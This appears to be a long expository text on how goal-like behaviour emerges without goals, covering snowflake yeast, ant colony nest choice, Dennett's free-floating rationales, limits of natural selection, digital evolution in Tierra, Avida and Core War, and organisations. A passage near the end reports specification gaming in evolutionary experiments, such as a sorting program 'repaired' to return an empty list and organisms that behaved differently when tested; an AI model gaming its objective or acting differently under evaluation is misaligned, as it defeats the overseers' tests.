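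Bozdag and colleagues kept up this kind of selection for 600 daily rounds, or about 3,000 generations. They deleted the gene *ACE2* so that the yeast would form snowflake clusters from the start, and ran five populations in each of three conditions. In the five populations that lived without oxygen, the clusters grew large enough to see with the naked eye. Their average radius rose from 16 to 434 micrometres, a 20,000-fold increase in volume, and their average size from about 100 cells to about 450,000. They also became more than 10,000 times tougher. As a material, the ancestor was about 100 times weaker than gelatin, while its descendants had the strength and toughness of wood.

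Individual cells became longer, from 1.2 to 2.7 times their own width, but no stiffer. The longer cells at first reduced crowding inside the cluster. Later the long branches wound around one another, so a cluster could stay in one piece even after many of the bonds between its cells had broken. The ten populations that could use oxygen stayed microscopic despite 600 days of daily selection for size, probably because oxygen was scarce in the tubes and didn't reach the inner cells of a large cluster.

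These experiments show how quickly a new level of organisation can appear, but the researchers imposed the selection pressure. Ratcliff and colleagues say that they chose settling because it was practical, and they don't claim that it is common in nature. The clusters are organisms only in a thin sense, and they aren't agents. They sink quickly because their ancestors were selected for sinking quickly. If sinking became fatal, each cluster would still sink, and the trait would change only over generations. Becoming one organism is therefore separate from coming to have goals, and snowflake yeast has made some progress only towards the first.

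### What keeps the cells together

A cell that takes the benefits of living in a cluster and puts all its own resources into dividing should leave more descendants than its neighbours. If such cheats spread, the cluster falls apart. Whether they do depends on who shares a cluster with whom, and the selection term in Price's equation shows why. As Gardner explains, one can split it into two parts,

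$$\mathrm{Cov}(w,z) = \mathrm{Cov}(\bar w_g, \bar z_g) + \mathrm{E}_g[\mathrm{Cov}_g(w,z)].$$

The covariance between fitness and a trait has two parts. The covariance between the groups' average fitness $\bar w_g$ and average trait $\bar z_g$ measures selection between groups, and the average of the covariances within each group measures selection within groups.

In a simple model, two groups of cells are the same size, and each contains both cooperators and cheats. Each cell has a baseline of one offspring, plus 0.3 times the share of cooperators in its group, minus 0.1 if it cooperates. Cooperators initially make up half of all the cells, but their share can differ between the two groups.

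| | Mixed groups (75% and 25% cooperators) | Uniform groups (100% and 0% cooperators) |
|---|---|---|
| Selection between groups | +1.1 points | +4.5 points |
| Selection within groups | −1.7 points | 0 |
| Cooperators' share after one generation | 49.4% | 54.5% |

The costs and benefits are identical in both columns. Cooperation declines in the mixed groups because the cheats in each group do better than the cooperators beside them. The uniform groups have no internal variation for selection to work on, so only the competition between groups remains. Biologists argued for decades over whether to explain cooperation by its advantage to groups or by relatives helping copies of their own genes. According to Gardner, the two explanations divide the same covariance differently.

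Snowflake yeast forms genetically uniform groups because of the way its clusters grow and break apart. *ACE2* normally makes daughter cells separate from their mothers. Without it, they stay attached where they were born, so all the cells in a broken-off branch descend from the one at its base. *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast* describes this as a genetic bottleneck of a single cell. A mutant that arises in a cluster will sooner or later be at the base of a branch that breaks off, forming a new cluster made up entirely of its own descendants. The shape of the cluster therefore protects the yeast against cheats without any special defences.

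Bozdag and colleagues checked that this was still true of the giant clusters. They grew red and green fluorescent versions of one strain together for five days, and each of the 70 clusters they examined was a single colour. But when they crushed the clusters, grew the pieces crowded together on a solid surface for two days, and returned them to liquid, 31 of 101 clusters contained both colours, because branches from neighbouring clusters had become entangled. So the entanglement that makes the clusters tough could also let in cells from other clusters, if the yeast lived somewhere more crowded than a shaken tube.

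Yeast cells can also form groups by sticking to whatever cells are nearby. *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* finds that these sticky clumps easily reach visible size, while snowflakes needed 400 to 600 transfers. But the cells in a sticky clump need not be related, which makes conflict between them possible. The paper describes an emerging consensus that clusters descended from one cell are the better foundation for complex organisms.

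Animals also start from a single cell, the fertilised egg, but their bodies grow far larger than a yeast cluster and live far longer, so mutant cells are bound to arise. Bodies therefore have further defences. Cells with badly damaged DNA often destroy themselves, and the immune system kills many that don't. Early in life, most animals also set aside the cells that will become eggs and sperm, so a liver cell that divides faster than its neighbours still leaves no descendants in the next generation of animals.

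Cancer occurs when these defences fail, and Ratcliff and colleagues call it a prime example of the breakdown of cooperation. The cells of a tumour differ from one another, pass on their mutations when they divide, and divide at different rates, so they meet Lewontin's conditions inside a single body. Lines of cells that ignore signals to stop dividing become more common, even though the tumour will nearly always die with its host. A few tumours have outlived their hosts. The facial cancer of Tasmanian devils, for example, spreads through bites, and its cells have outlived the devil they came from by decades.

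### How an ant colony chooses a nest

Ant colonies are a looser kind of whole. The workers move about separately and aren't genetically identical, but in most species they reproduce little or not at all and pass on their genes mainly through the queen, who is usually their mother. Colonies are interesting here because they make choices, sometimes better ones than their members make.

Stephen Pratt, a behavioural ecologist at Arizona State University, and his student Susan Edwards studied nest choice in *Temnothorax*, tiny ants that live in acorns and rock crevices and have to move when their nest breaks. Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* reports that they offered 26 colonies two artificial nests. One was dark inside, which ants like, but had a large entrance that is hard to defend. The other was brighter but had a small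 entrance. The colonies split about evenly between them. The researchers then added a decoy, such as a nest like the bright one but even brighter, and found that the decoys had no effect on the colonies' choices. Honeybees and hummingbirds that face a comparable choice between sources of nectar start to prefer the option that is better than the decoy, although the option itself hasn't changed.

Sasaki and Pratt later gave single ants and whole colonies the same choice. Isolated ants switched their preference between the two nests depending on which decoy they had encountered, but colonies did not. The colonies' consistency therefore doesn't come from consistent members.

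*Information Certainty Determines Social and Private Information Use in Ants* describes how an ant colony chooses a new nest site. Scouts search separately, and one that finds a suitable site goes home and leads a nestmate to it. The nestmate inspects the site for herself and may start recruiting in turn. Scouts recruit faster to better sites, so numbers there grow more quickly. Once enough ants are present at a site, the scouts stop leading nestmates one at a time and carry the rest of the colony over, which is much faster. In effect, the colony moves to whichever site first attracts a quorum.

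If one scout started at each of two sites, and the number of ants doubled every 20 minutes at the good site and every 40 minutes at the poor one, the good site would win by reaching a quorum of 16 after 80 minutes, when the poor one had four ants. No ant has to compare the two. Robinson, Franks and colleagues (2011), in *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making*, used models to show that an even simpler rule is enough, in which each scout recruits if a nest is good enough and otherwise keeps searching. A decoy distorts choices through comparison, so it has little opportunity to do so in a colony whose scouts mostly know one site each.

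Decision times support this account. Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018), in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, found that isolated ants took longer to settle with two nests to choose from than with one, as expected if they were comparing the two. Colonies were quicker with two, as in a race that ends when the first runner finishes. They also describe earlier work in which isolated ants did well with one good nest and one poor one but chose almost at random among four good and four poor, while colonies did equally well in both tests. They add that a worker rarely has to choose a nest alone in nature, so some of the colony's advantage may come from testing ants in a situation they did not evolve for.

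The advantage of colonies over single ants also depends on the task. Sasaki, Granovskiy and colleagues (2013), in *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult*, found that single ants beat colonies when the difference between the options was easy to perceive. Slime moulds, which have no brain, change their preference between two foods when a third appears. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* describes *Temnothorax* colonies as immune to this kind of inconsistency only in some situations.

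Within those limits, one can predict a colony's choice by treating the colony as a single chooser with a stable ranking of nests, and in the decoy experiments this works better for colonies than for individual ants. It is less clear that a colony would pass a test of agency like the one the rats passed. The researchers changed which nests were available, but not what happened to colonies that lived in them, so the experiments don't show whether a colony would start avoiding small entrances if they became dangerous. The ants can also do more than the quorum rule requires, since they remember nests they have visited and compare them when they have to. A colony that did qualify as an agent would therefore be built from parts that already had a good deal of agency, unlike the dog, whose cells have almost none.

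## Does natural selection itself have reasons?

A turtle hatchling crawls toward the light for a reason it doesn't know, and natural selection gave it that disposition. If selection knew the reason, or at least acted on it, then the process that produced animals with goals would have goals too, and evolution would no longer be an example of agents coming from something that is not an agent.

### A reason that nobody held

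The common cuckoo lays its eggs in the nests of smaller birds. Soon after hatching, while it is still blind and naked, a cuckoo chick works the host's eggs onto its back one at a time and heaves them out of the nest. There is a good reason to do this, since the foster parents can bring only so much food and a chick with no nestmates gets all of it. But the chick, which has never seen food shared, does not understand this reason, and neither did its mother, who left after laying. Like the hatchling's reason for crawling toward the light, this is a free-floating rationale. It explains why the behaviour spread, since chicks that cleared the nest ate better and left more descendants, but no one understood it until naturalists worked it out.

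*In Search of Dennett's Free-Floating Rationales* (Benzon, 2015) goes back to the 1983 article in which Dennett introduced the term. The article's main example was a ground-nesting bird that pretends to have a broken wing, which draws predators away from its chicks. Dennett wrote out the reasoning the bird would need: the predator will find the chicks unless something distracts it, it would follow a bird it thought it could catch, and it would think so if the bird seemed unable to fly. He doubted that any bird thinks this, and thought it more likely that the bird feels a sudden urge to perform the display without knowing why. But the display exists because it fools predators, so he attributed the rationale to the bird's evolving lineage instead of the bird. Such rationales also help with prediction. For example, we would not expect moths to have eye spots on their wings where their only predators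 are bats, which see poorly.

Benzon accepts nearly all of this but objects to the term, which he thinks turns an idea into a thing. In his view, the rationale is a concept in observers' minds, and what exists in the world is a pattern of interaction between bird, chicks and predator. Dennett replies that rationales are no more ghostly than centres of gravity, which asteroids had before there were physicists. Both accept that the pattern existed before anyone observed it, so they seem to disagree mainly about whether to call it a reason.

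### Competence without comprehension

In 1868 Robert MacKenzie complained that Darwin's theory put "Absolute Ignorance" in the place of "Absolute Wisdom", because it implied that one could make a perfect and beautiful machine without knowing how to make it. In *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"*, Dennett (2009) accepts this description of the theory but thinks Darwin was right. He compares Darwin's idea with Alan Turing's insight that a machine can compute perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is.

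Dennett calls this competence without comprehension, the ability to do something well without understanding it, and he applies the term to selection as well as to animals. In a 2014 essay that Benzon quotes, he described selection as an "automatic reason finder", but selection has no mind and no reasons of its own. Differences in reproduction were enough for it to "find" the cuckoo's reason. Chicks that pushed at whatever touched their backs replaced those that lay still. Each birth and death in that process had a cause, which answers the question "how come?", and by the end the question "what for?" had an answer too.

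Dennett (2018), in *Comment to Clatterbuck*, argues that comprehension is almost always optional and that even in humans it is partial. For example, children learn to use words before they notice they are using them. He therefore recommends that researchers start by assuming an animal lacks human-level understanding, and give up that assumption only if the evidence requires it.

### The dispute over Mother Nature

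Dennett argues that talk of what "Mother Nature" wanted is more than a figure of speech that biologists could drop, even if selection has no reasons of its own. He thinks they need the intentional stance, which makes sense of behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires, to understand selection. In principle, someone could describe every birth and death in the cuckoo's history in purely physical terms, but the description would leave out what the successful chicks had in common and what would have happened if the foster parents could have fed any number of young.

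Von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, agrees that a physical description misses the pattern, but he denies that we need to ascribe beliefs to selection to see it. Beliefs are useful in explanations because they can be false. If a driver wanted to stop but didn't, the fact that he mistook the clutch for the brake helps explain why. Suppose Mother Nature wants the animals in a population to reproduce, and believes that good eyesight helps them do so. She could be mistaken only if animals with poor eyesight happened to leave more offspring, for instance because lightning kept striking the others. This could happen among a few animals, but it is very unlikely among thousands over many generations. If it seemed to happen, biologists would look for a hidden disadvantage of good eyesight. Mother Nature's settled beliefs would therefore always match the facts, so we can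 explain the outcome by the facts without mentioning her beliefs.

The argument is weaker for small populations, where harmful variants sometimes take over by chance. But biologists explain those cases by saying that chance outweighed selection, not that Mother Nature was misinformed.

It is also hard to say what Mother Nature wants once we look beyond a single population, because selection makes predators better at catching prey and prey better at escaping them. Von Bülow suggests treating selection as a filter that keeps raising some quality and whatever contributes to it. He calls this the selection stance and thinks it may also suit the immune system and learning by reward. He concedes that biologists still have to think about purposes, and sometimes beliefs, to work out why a trait helps. The broken-wing display makes sense only if we consider what a fox wants and what it will think.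 But ascribing wants and thoughts to the fox doesn't require ascribing any to selection.

### Stricter grounds for ascribing goals

In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1993) argues that talk of goals is legitimate only when no single link between stimulus and movement covers the behaviour. He calls this the unity condition. An animal that brings its tentacles to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical fails it, because that one link covers everything the animal does. Another animal runs, swims or climbs to get food, prompted by a smell on one occasion and a sound on another. These episodes have nothing in common except that each movement was likely to bring it food. If we say that it wants food, we can predict that it will dig when the food is underground. Thermostats fail the condition, and the cuckoo chick probably does too, since its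 pushing seems to be one response to the feel of something against its back.

Bennett thought it coherent to talk about Mother Nature's plans, because evolution resembles purposeful behaviour in the abstract. But he denied that we need those plans to say what an animal thinks. Dennett had argued that we do, because they settle what counts as a mistake. On his view, a fly-eating animal that snaps at a piece of bark has made a mistake if the snapping evolved to catch flies. Bennett would look at the rest of the animal's behaviour instead. If it pursues flies in other ways too but passes up every other chance to eat bark, it probably took the bark for a fly. He added that people ascribed thoughts and wants long before anyone had a theory of evolution.

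Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, replies that the same behaviour can look like a unified aim to one theorist and a list of separate reflexes to another. No system responds appropriately to every new circumstance, so systems can only approximate having a goal, some better than others. Some engineers habitually adopt whatever solution occurs to them, much as selection favours whatever useful variant happens to arise. Dennett concludes that engineers and selection differ only in degree.

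A larger difference seems to be that selection responds only to what has already affected reproduction, whereas even a dull engineer can allow for stronger winds on a bridge next year if a client warns of them. It is also unclear whether selection meets Bennett's condition. Eyes, wings and feigned injuries can all be explained by the rule that variants whose carriers leave more offspring become more common, although they look like products of a unified aim because they have little in common except that they helped their owners reproduce. Selection follows this rule in every environment, much as a thermostat follows its own rule, and calling it a desire doesn't help us predict anything more.

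### Traits that always occur together

Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, argued that biologists are not entitled to say natural selection selected hearts for pumping blood. Hearts also make a thumping noise, and if every animal with one trait has the other, then whatever favours animals that pump also favours animals that thump. A breeder could select for one and not the other by having it in mind, but natural selection has no mind, so Fodor concluded that it cannot distinguish between them. He did not deny that the pumping, rather than the noise, keeps animals alive.

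Dennett has to answer this, because a free-floating rationale is a claim about what selection favoured a trait for. He insists that selection does discriminate. Hearts, for example, spread because they were good at circulating blood. When the evidence supports two accounts of a trait's purpose equally well, he thinks there is no further fact about which is right. In his direct reply to Fodor, *Granny versus mother nature*, he accuses Fodor of missing the chief beauty of Darwin's vision, which is that it can explain how meaning arises by small steps from things that have none.

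Selection for one trait rather than another doesn't seem to require anything like a mind, though Dennett and Fodor both assume that it does. Dennett grants natural selection something like a mind, and Fodor does not. In a toy that the philosopher Elliott Sober described in 1984, a child shakes balls of different sizes through a series of sieves, and only the smallest, which are all green, reach the bottom. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them for their size, because only small balls fit through the holes. A large ball painted green would stay at the top. We can tell that the toy selects for size rather than color without imagining that it has preferences.

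In the same way, a silent heart that pumped normally would keep an animal alive. Fodor could reply that selection has never acted on such a heart. But he accepts that pumping and thumping differ causally, and "selected for" needs to mean no more than that. The philosopher Jon Ringen also held that biologists can understand "selection for" without asking what Mother Nature had in mind, a view that Dennett rejects. If Ringen is right, biologists can keep free-floating rationales without assuming a designer.

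### Organisms as agents, or the process as one

In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes two ways biologists talk about agents. They may treat an organism as an agent whose traits are means to survival and reproduction, as when they say a cuckoo chick is trying to get more food. Or they may treat selection as an agent that chooses among variants, as when they say Mother Nature chose the chicks that push eggs out of the nest. *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* traces the practice of describing organisms as if they had purposes back to Immanuel Kant, who thought such judgements guide our study of nature but are not part of what makes experience of it possible.

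Okasha sees a stronger case for treating organisms as agents than for treating natural selection as one, provided the organisms have what he calls unity of purpose, meaning that their traits work toward the same end. For example, a cuckoo chick pushes its host's eggs out of the nest and begs, and both behaviors help it get food. Some organisms lack this unity, as when certain genes spread at the expense of the rest, so learning that an organism has it is informative.

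Selection does not reliably promote any comparable end. It can even lower the average fitness of the population, which is the most obvious candidate. If all the trees in a forest stayed short, they would get as much light as if they were all tall, and they could put the resources they saved on wood into seeds. But a slightly taller tree in a short forest gets more light than its neighbours, so the trees evolve to be taller and produce fewer seeds.

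The biologist Alan Grafen tried to give a mathematical basis for treating organisms as agents. He compared the Price equation, which separates the effect of selection from that of transmission, with the problem an individual would face if it chose its traits to maximise its fitness. He proved that every individual has the best available traits if and only if selection changes no gene frequencies and no available variant could spread.

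These proofs describe a population at an optimum but don't show that selection will take it there. Where malaria is common, one copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against it, while two copies cause severe anaemia. Suppose fitness is 1 with one copy, 0.9 with none and 0 with two. The gene's frequency then settles at

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 1} \approx 9\%,$$

and only about 17% of newborns have exactly one copy. Selection no longer changes the gene's frequency, but most people don't have the fittest combination, because parents with one copy pass it to only half their children on average. A new variant that protected everyone could spread, but it would have to arise first. Social behaviour makes the problem harder, because the best trait for one individual may then depend on what others do.

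### What selection cannot do without foresight

Dennett describes evolution as a hill-climbing process that saves whatever appears to be local progress. It cannot accept a present loss for a later gain. Suppose two mutations together raise fitness by 10%, but either one alone lowers it by 5%. An investor might accept the initial loss. Under selection, carriers of only one mutation become about 5% rarer relative to non-carriers each generation. After 100 generations their relative numbers have fallen by more than 99%, since $0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$. The population can still acquire both mutations by luck, if the second arises in a carrier of the first before the carriers die out, or if the population is small enough for chance to outweigh selection. Von Bülow counts the inability to accept a temporary loss among selection's shortcomings as a designer, along with the fact that mutations arise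 regardless of whether they would be useful.

The nerve that controls a giraffe's larynx shows the result. It runs from the brain down the neck, loops around an artery near the heart and comes back up, a detour of several metres. The route was short in the giraffe's fish ancestors and grew longer as necks did. An engineer would have moved the nerve to the other side of the artery, but no series of small, useful changes would have done so.

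Selection can also spread a trait that destroys the species. In 1967 the biologist W. D. Hamilton analysed a Y chromosome whose carriers have only sons. An ordinary male passes his Y chromosome to half his offspring, while a carrier passes his to all of them. If carriers otherwise do as well as other males, the ratio of carriers to other males doubles every generation, even as the population approaches extinction. Starting from one male in 1,000, carriers are in the majority after ten generations. After 20, fewer than one birth in 2,000 is female, and the population is close to extinction.

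Long before then, selection will also favour any gene elsewhere in the genome that restores daughters, because daughters have become scarce. But such a gene may not arise in time. Dennett makes the same point about snails with a parasite that castrates them. Ringen had written that optimality principles predict the snails' best response will emerge, and Dennett answers that it may or may not. If it doesn't, the parasites may drive both the snails and themselves extinct, or the two may continue indefinitely in a rough balance. Extinction makes ruinous traits rarer among the species that remain, but it cannot help a species that already has one.

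## What happens when programs that copy themselves compete?

Programs that copy themselves, sometimes with errors, and compete for limited memory meet the conditions for natural selection. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) argue that such systems are real cases of evolution, not just simulations of it. Biologists can keep every ancestor of these programs, whereas the animals between the giraffe and its fish ancestors are dead, so biologists have to work out from fossils and living relatives how the nerve to its larynx got so long.

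Programs also provide the cleanest test of whether goal-like behaviour can come from parts without goals. An instruction to add one to a number clearly has no goals, whereas people can disagree about whether a cell does. Researchers can also record any aspect of a system of self-copying programs without disturbing it, as the biologist Thomas Ray points out in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*.

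Biologists and philosophers call something a replicator if it gets copied and its features affect how often that happens. Genes and self-copying programs are both replicators.

### Tierra

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes a simulated computer called Tierra, in which Ray placed a single program of 80 instructions. The program searches memory for two patterns that mark its beginning and end, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, and reserves an empty block of that size. A loop then copies its instructions into the block one at a time. A "divide" instruction gives the copy its own simulated processor, and the original starts copying itself again. The first copy takes 839 steps and each later one takes 813.

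Tierra's memory holds 60,000 instructions. After about 400,000 steps, about 375 copies fill most of it, and a routine that Ray called the reaper starts removing programs to make room for new ones. New programs join the bottom of a queue and the reaper removes the one at the top, so older programs are usually removed first. A program also moves up the queue when one of its instructions fails, so faulty programs tend to be removed sooner. Tierra also flips a bit at random about once for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so some copies differ from their parents.

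Programs can read and run each other's instructions but cannot write in each other's memory. Ray designed the first program only to copy itself, not to run other programs' instructions.

### Parasites and resistance

A single flipped bit can produce a parasite. The ancestor marks its copying loop with the pattern 1100 and its end with 1110. If the third digit of 1100 flips, the loop's marker becomes 1110 too, so the search for the end stops too early and the program calculates its length as 45 instructions. It then copies only those 45 instructions, which don't include the copying loop.

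The short program cannot reproduce alone. But when it calls for a copying loop, Tierra searches the surrounding memory, usually within 200 to 400 instructions, and may find a neighbour's loop, which then copies the short program. Parasites like this typically appeared within the first few million steps. When they became so common that hosts were scarce, most of their searches failed, the reaper removed them, and the hosts recovered.

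More types followed, and Ray recorded their lengths.

| Length (instructions) | Type | How it reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | Ancestor | Runs its own copying loop |
| 45 | Parasite | Runs a neighbour's copying loop |
| 79 | Resistant host | Runs its own loop, and the 45-instruction parasite dies out around it |
| 51 | Evading parasite | Runs the loop of the resistant host |
| 80 (19 differ from the ancestor) | Hyper-parasite | Runs its own loop and takes over the processors of parasites |
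| 61 | Social program | Reproduces only beside similar programs |
| 27 | Cheater | Sits between social programs and intercepts their processors |

Ray tested resistance by placing one 45-instruction parasite between two resistant hosts. The parasite reproduced a little and then disappeared, whereas it coexisted indefinitely with the ancestor. He did not determine how the resistance worked or how the 51-instruction parasite got around it, but he found that 14 other parasites of the same length could not get around it.

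When a parasite runs the hyper-parasite's copying loop, its processor continues into code that replaces the parasite's address and length with the hyper-parasite's, so from then on it copies the hyper-parasite. Hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct and left a community of close relatives, in which the social programs evolved and then the cheaters. Cells that live in clusters face the same problem with cheaters.

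### Rewards for logic in Avida

Tierra's programs became better at copying and at exploiting one another, but they did no other work. In Avida, a later system, researchers can reward programs for performing tasks. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida to study how a complicated ability evolves. The researchers started each population with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could copy itself but do nothing else.

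The researchers gave extra processor time to programs that performed any of nine logic functions on numbers they read in. The two simplest, NOT and NAND, each doubled a program's speed. Harder functions multiplied it by 4, 8 or 16, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two 32-digit binary numbers and gives a 1 wherever their digits match and a 0 wherever they differ. The programs had only one built-in logic instruction and had to use it at least five times to perform EQU. The rewards multiplied together, so a program that performed all nine functions got $2^{25}$, or about 34 million, times as much processor time as one of the same length that performed none.

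| Functions that earned extra time | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 124 of 360 (34%) |
| Only EQU | 0 of 50 |

Populations rewarded only for EQU never evolved it, even though they tried more distinct programs on average (21.5 million) than populations rewarded for all nine functions (12.2 million). No particular simpler function was necessary, but programs needed some useful intermediate steps.

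Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had rigged the experiment by rewarding those steps. They replied that evolutionary theory requires this, because complex features evolve from simpler ones that were already useful. That is a fair defence of Darwin, but the experiment shows only what selection does when the intermediate steps are rewarded, not how often they are rewarded elsewhere.

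The researchers also traced one population's entire line of descent. EQU appeared at the 111th genetic change from the ancestor. Of those changes, 45 were helpful, 48 made no difference and 18 were harmful. The change just before EQU had disabled NAND and cut the program's fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever had that version of the code, so the lineage got past this temporary loss only by luck. When the researchers reversed that change in the first program with EQU, the program lost EQU. In three of the 23 populations, EQU depended on a harmful change one step earlier.

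### Copying that nobody wrote

Tierra and Avida both start with a hand-written program that copies itself. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) contrasts such systems with those in which self-copying arises on its own, and mentions that John Koza found self-copying Lisp programs by random search.

An experiment in *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) began with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes. Only 10 of the 256 possible byte values are instructions in its programming language, an extension of the deliberately minimal Brainfuck. In each round, the computer joined the strings in random pairs, ran each pair as one program that could overwrite itself, and separated the halves. Nothing scored the strings, and because their number stayed fixed, a string could spread only by overwriting others.

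Self-copying programs took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds. It is hard to detect them one by one, because a copier may occupy only part of a string or write its copy in a shifted position. The researchers therefore measured the whole collection with a quantity they call high-order entropy,

$$H - \frac{K}{n}.$$

Here $H$ is the entropy per byte, which depends only on how often each byte value occurs, and $n$ is the number of bytes. $K$ is the length of the shortest program that could produce the whole collection, which they estimated by compressing it. Random bytes have an entropy of 8 bits each and do not compress, so the difference is about zero. If every string became a copy of one program of 64 different bytes, $H$ would be 6 bits but the collection would compress to almost nothing, so the difference would be close to 6.

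The researchers also tagged every byte with the time and place it first appeared, and programs that copied a byte copied its tag too. In a run without a takeover, about 3 million of the original 8 million tags remained. In a run with a takeover, the number suddenly dropped and a few tags dominated. By following the tags, they traced the first copier in one run to a particular string at round 2,355.

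Few copiers seem to have been present at the start, since only three of 1,000 runs had a takeover within 128 rounds. Even when the researchers added a working copier by hand, it took over within 128 rounds in only 22% of runs, because other programs often overwrote it. Takeovers happened about as often with random mutation switched off. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that copiers arose mostly because strings rewrote themselves and one another.

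A later study by a team that includes two of the same researchers weakens this conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector for individual copiers. It runs a string next to random noise several times and checks how much of the string survives. The interacting strings produced their first copier after an average of 5 million tested strings, while drawing completely random strings took 29 million. But drawing strings took only 94,000 when about half the bytes came from a short list containing the instructions and one value that helps a copier find the right place to write.

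Random mutation also produced a copier with this mixture, after about 1.9 million strings when one byte in 200 changed each time. With all byte values equally likely, the same mutation rate took 950 million strings, 190 times as many as interaction took. The 2024 conclusion therefore seems to hold when mutation picks all byte values equally often, but not when someone has tuned the mixture, even in a simple way.

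Copiers still need strings to interact before they can take over. A copier that arises by mutation in an isolated string has nothing to overwrite, so it stays rare. When Knierim and colleagues blocked copying that joined too many previously separate pieces, copiers still appeared but no longer took over.

### Core War with a language model

Core War is a programming game from 1984 in which programs called warriors share a circular memory, typically of 8,000 cells, and the last one running wins. Ray thought such programs were unlikely to evolve. Their language has about $10^{11}$ possible instructions, counting the numbers attached to them, compared with 32 in Tierra. Other researchers later evolved warriors, though mostly in small memories.

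In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to write the changes. They gave the model a warrior's code and asked it to make changes that might improve it. At each moment, a scoring rule divided a fixed amount of credit among the warriors still running, so a warrior scored best by surviving while its opponents crashed. In each round, the researchers evolved a new champion against the earlier ones.

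A warrior evolved against a single opponent beat or tied with only about 28% of human-written warriors on average. Over more rounds, champions improved against human-written warriors they had never faced. Across 96 runs with different starting programs, their behaviour became more alike, although their code did not. Kumar and colleagues compare this convergence to eyes evolving separately in insects and mammals, but describe it as weak. Every run used the same language model and scoring rule, which may explain part of the convergence.

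This arms race is one-sided because the old champions never change. It is also closer to breeding than to what happens in Tierra, since the search procedure selects which warriors to keep.

### Where the direction comes from

In Core War, the scoring rule clearly sets the direction of evolution. The same is true of EQU in Avida, where 20 of the 23 mutations that first produced EQU would have been harmful if the researchers had not rewarded it.

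But evolution follows the rule as written, which may differ from what its author meant. Lehman and colleagues collected first-hand accounts of this from researchers. Karl Sims wanted simulated creatures that could walk or crawl, and scored them on how fast they moved across the ground. Some evolved into tall, rigid towers that reached a high speed by falling over. Another team, including Westley Weimer and Stephanie Forrest, tried to use evolution to repair a faulty sorting program, and scored each version on whether the numbers in its output were in order. The winning version returned an empty list, which contains no numbers out of order. In other experiments, organisms evolved to behave differently when researchers were testing them.

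Ray did not reward any behaviour in Tierra, but the way he allocated processor time affected how long the programs became. When every program got the same amount of time, short programs had the advantage, and many small parasites evolved. When each program got time in proportion to its length, the common lengths stayed around 80 instructions for a long period and then jumped to between 400 and 800. With a setting that favoured long programs, one run produced programs of more than 23,000 instructions.

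He made parasitism possible, though he did not choose it, by letting programs run one another's code. If he had blocked this, the 45-instruction program could not have reproduced.

The instruction set also affects whether copying starts. In one version of the language Forth that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested, a single byte can copy itself, and copiers took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, the shortest copier they could write took 60 bytes, and none ever arose from random strings. None arose in a variant they designed with a 25-byte copier, either. But when they added a working copier to either version, it often took over quickly.

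The experimenters' rules therefore determine which programs can arise and which features help a program copy itself. The physical environment does the same for living things, so this does not make digital evolution any less a case of evolution. But we cannot infer from Tierra how often parasites would appear under different rules. The experimenters did not have to specify that programs should persist or exploit their neighbours. Programs that did so became more common because they left more copies.

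### Arms races without planning

Ray wrote that his creatures "invent their own fitness functions", meaning that their success came to depend on the other programs as well as on the computer. For example, a parasite that did well among the ancestors did badly once resistant hosts were common. No program represented this change or prepared for it. There was a good reason to run a neighbour's copying loop, but no program represented that reason either, so it was what Dennett calls a free-floating rationale.

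The 45-instruction parasite is not an agent as defined here. If someone moves it away from all hosts, it repeats the same failed search until the reaper removes it. A parasite that can live with resistant hosts has to come from a mutation, just as a bacterium with a new swimming rule does.

Tierra's communities did not act to preserve themselves either. In two long runs, the programs grew much longer while the mutation rate stayed the same, so each copy contained more errors. Eventually few programs could reproduce accurately, and both communities died out.

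None of these experiments has shown an evolved program planning, in the sense of comparing possible actions before taking one. In the Core War study, any foresight would have been in the language model that rewrote the warriors, since the warriors only ran their code. The lack of planning in these experiments is only weak evidence about what selection could produce elsewhere. Ray described Tierra's physical environment as quite simple, with uniform memory and processor time distributed rather evenly. A program that could plan would gain little there, and its extra instructions would take time to copy.

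## How do organisations pursue ends that no member chose?

Ray wrote the rules that Tierra's programs ran under, but the programs did things he had not chosen. People in organisations also work under rules somebody else wrote, and their combined work can serve an end none of them chose. Unlike the programs, people have goals of their own, so the difficulty is explaining how the organisation's ends come to differ from theirs.

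### Divided decisions

Herbert Simon, a political scientist, explained in *Administrative Behavior* (1947) that organisations divide up decisions that are too big for one person. Each member takes some premises from colleagues and works out only what remains. A factory manager plans next year's output from the sales department's forecast and the finance department's budget without checking either, and the sales staff promise delivery dates based on the manager's plan. The final decision may rest on premises that no member has considered together.

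In 1963 Richard Cyert and James March added that the departments of a firm usually have conflicting goals, which the firm seldom reconciles and instead pursues one at a time. A firm may cut its inventory in spring to save money and rebuild it in autumn because customers have complained, without anyone deciding how to weigh savings against customer satisfaction.

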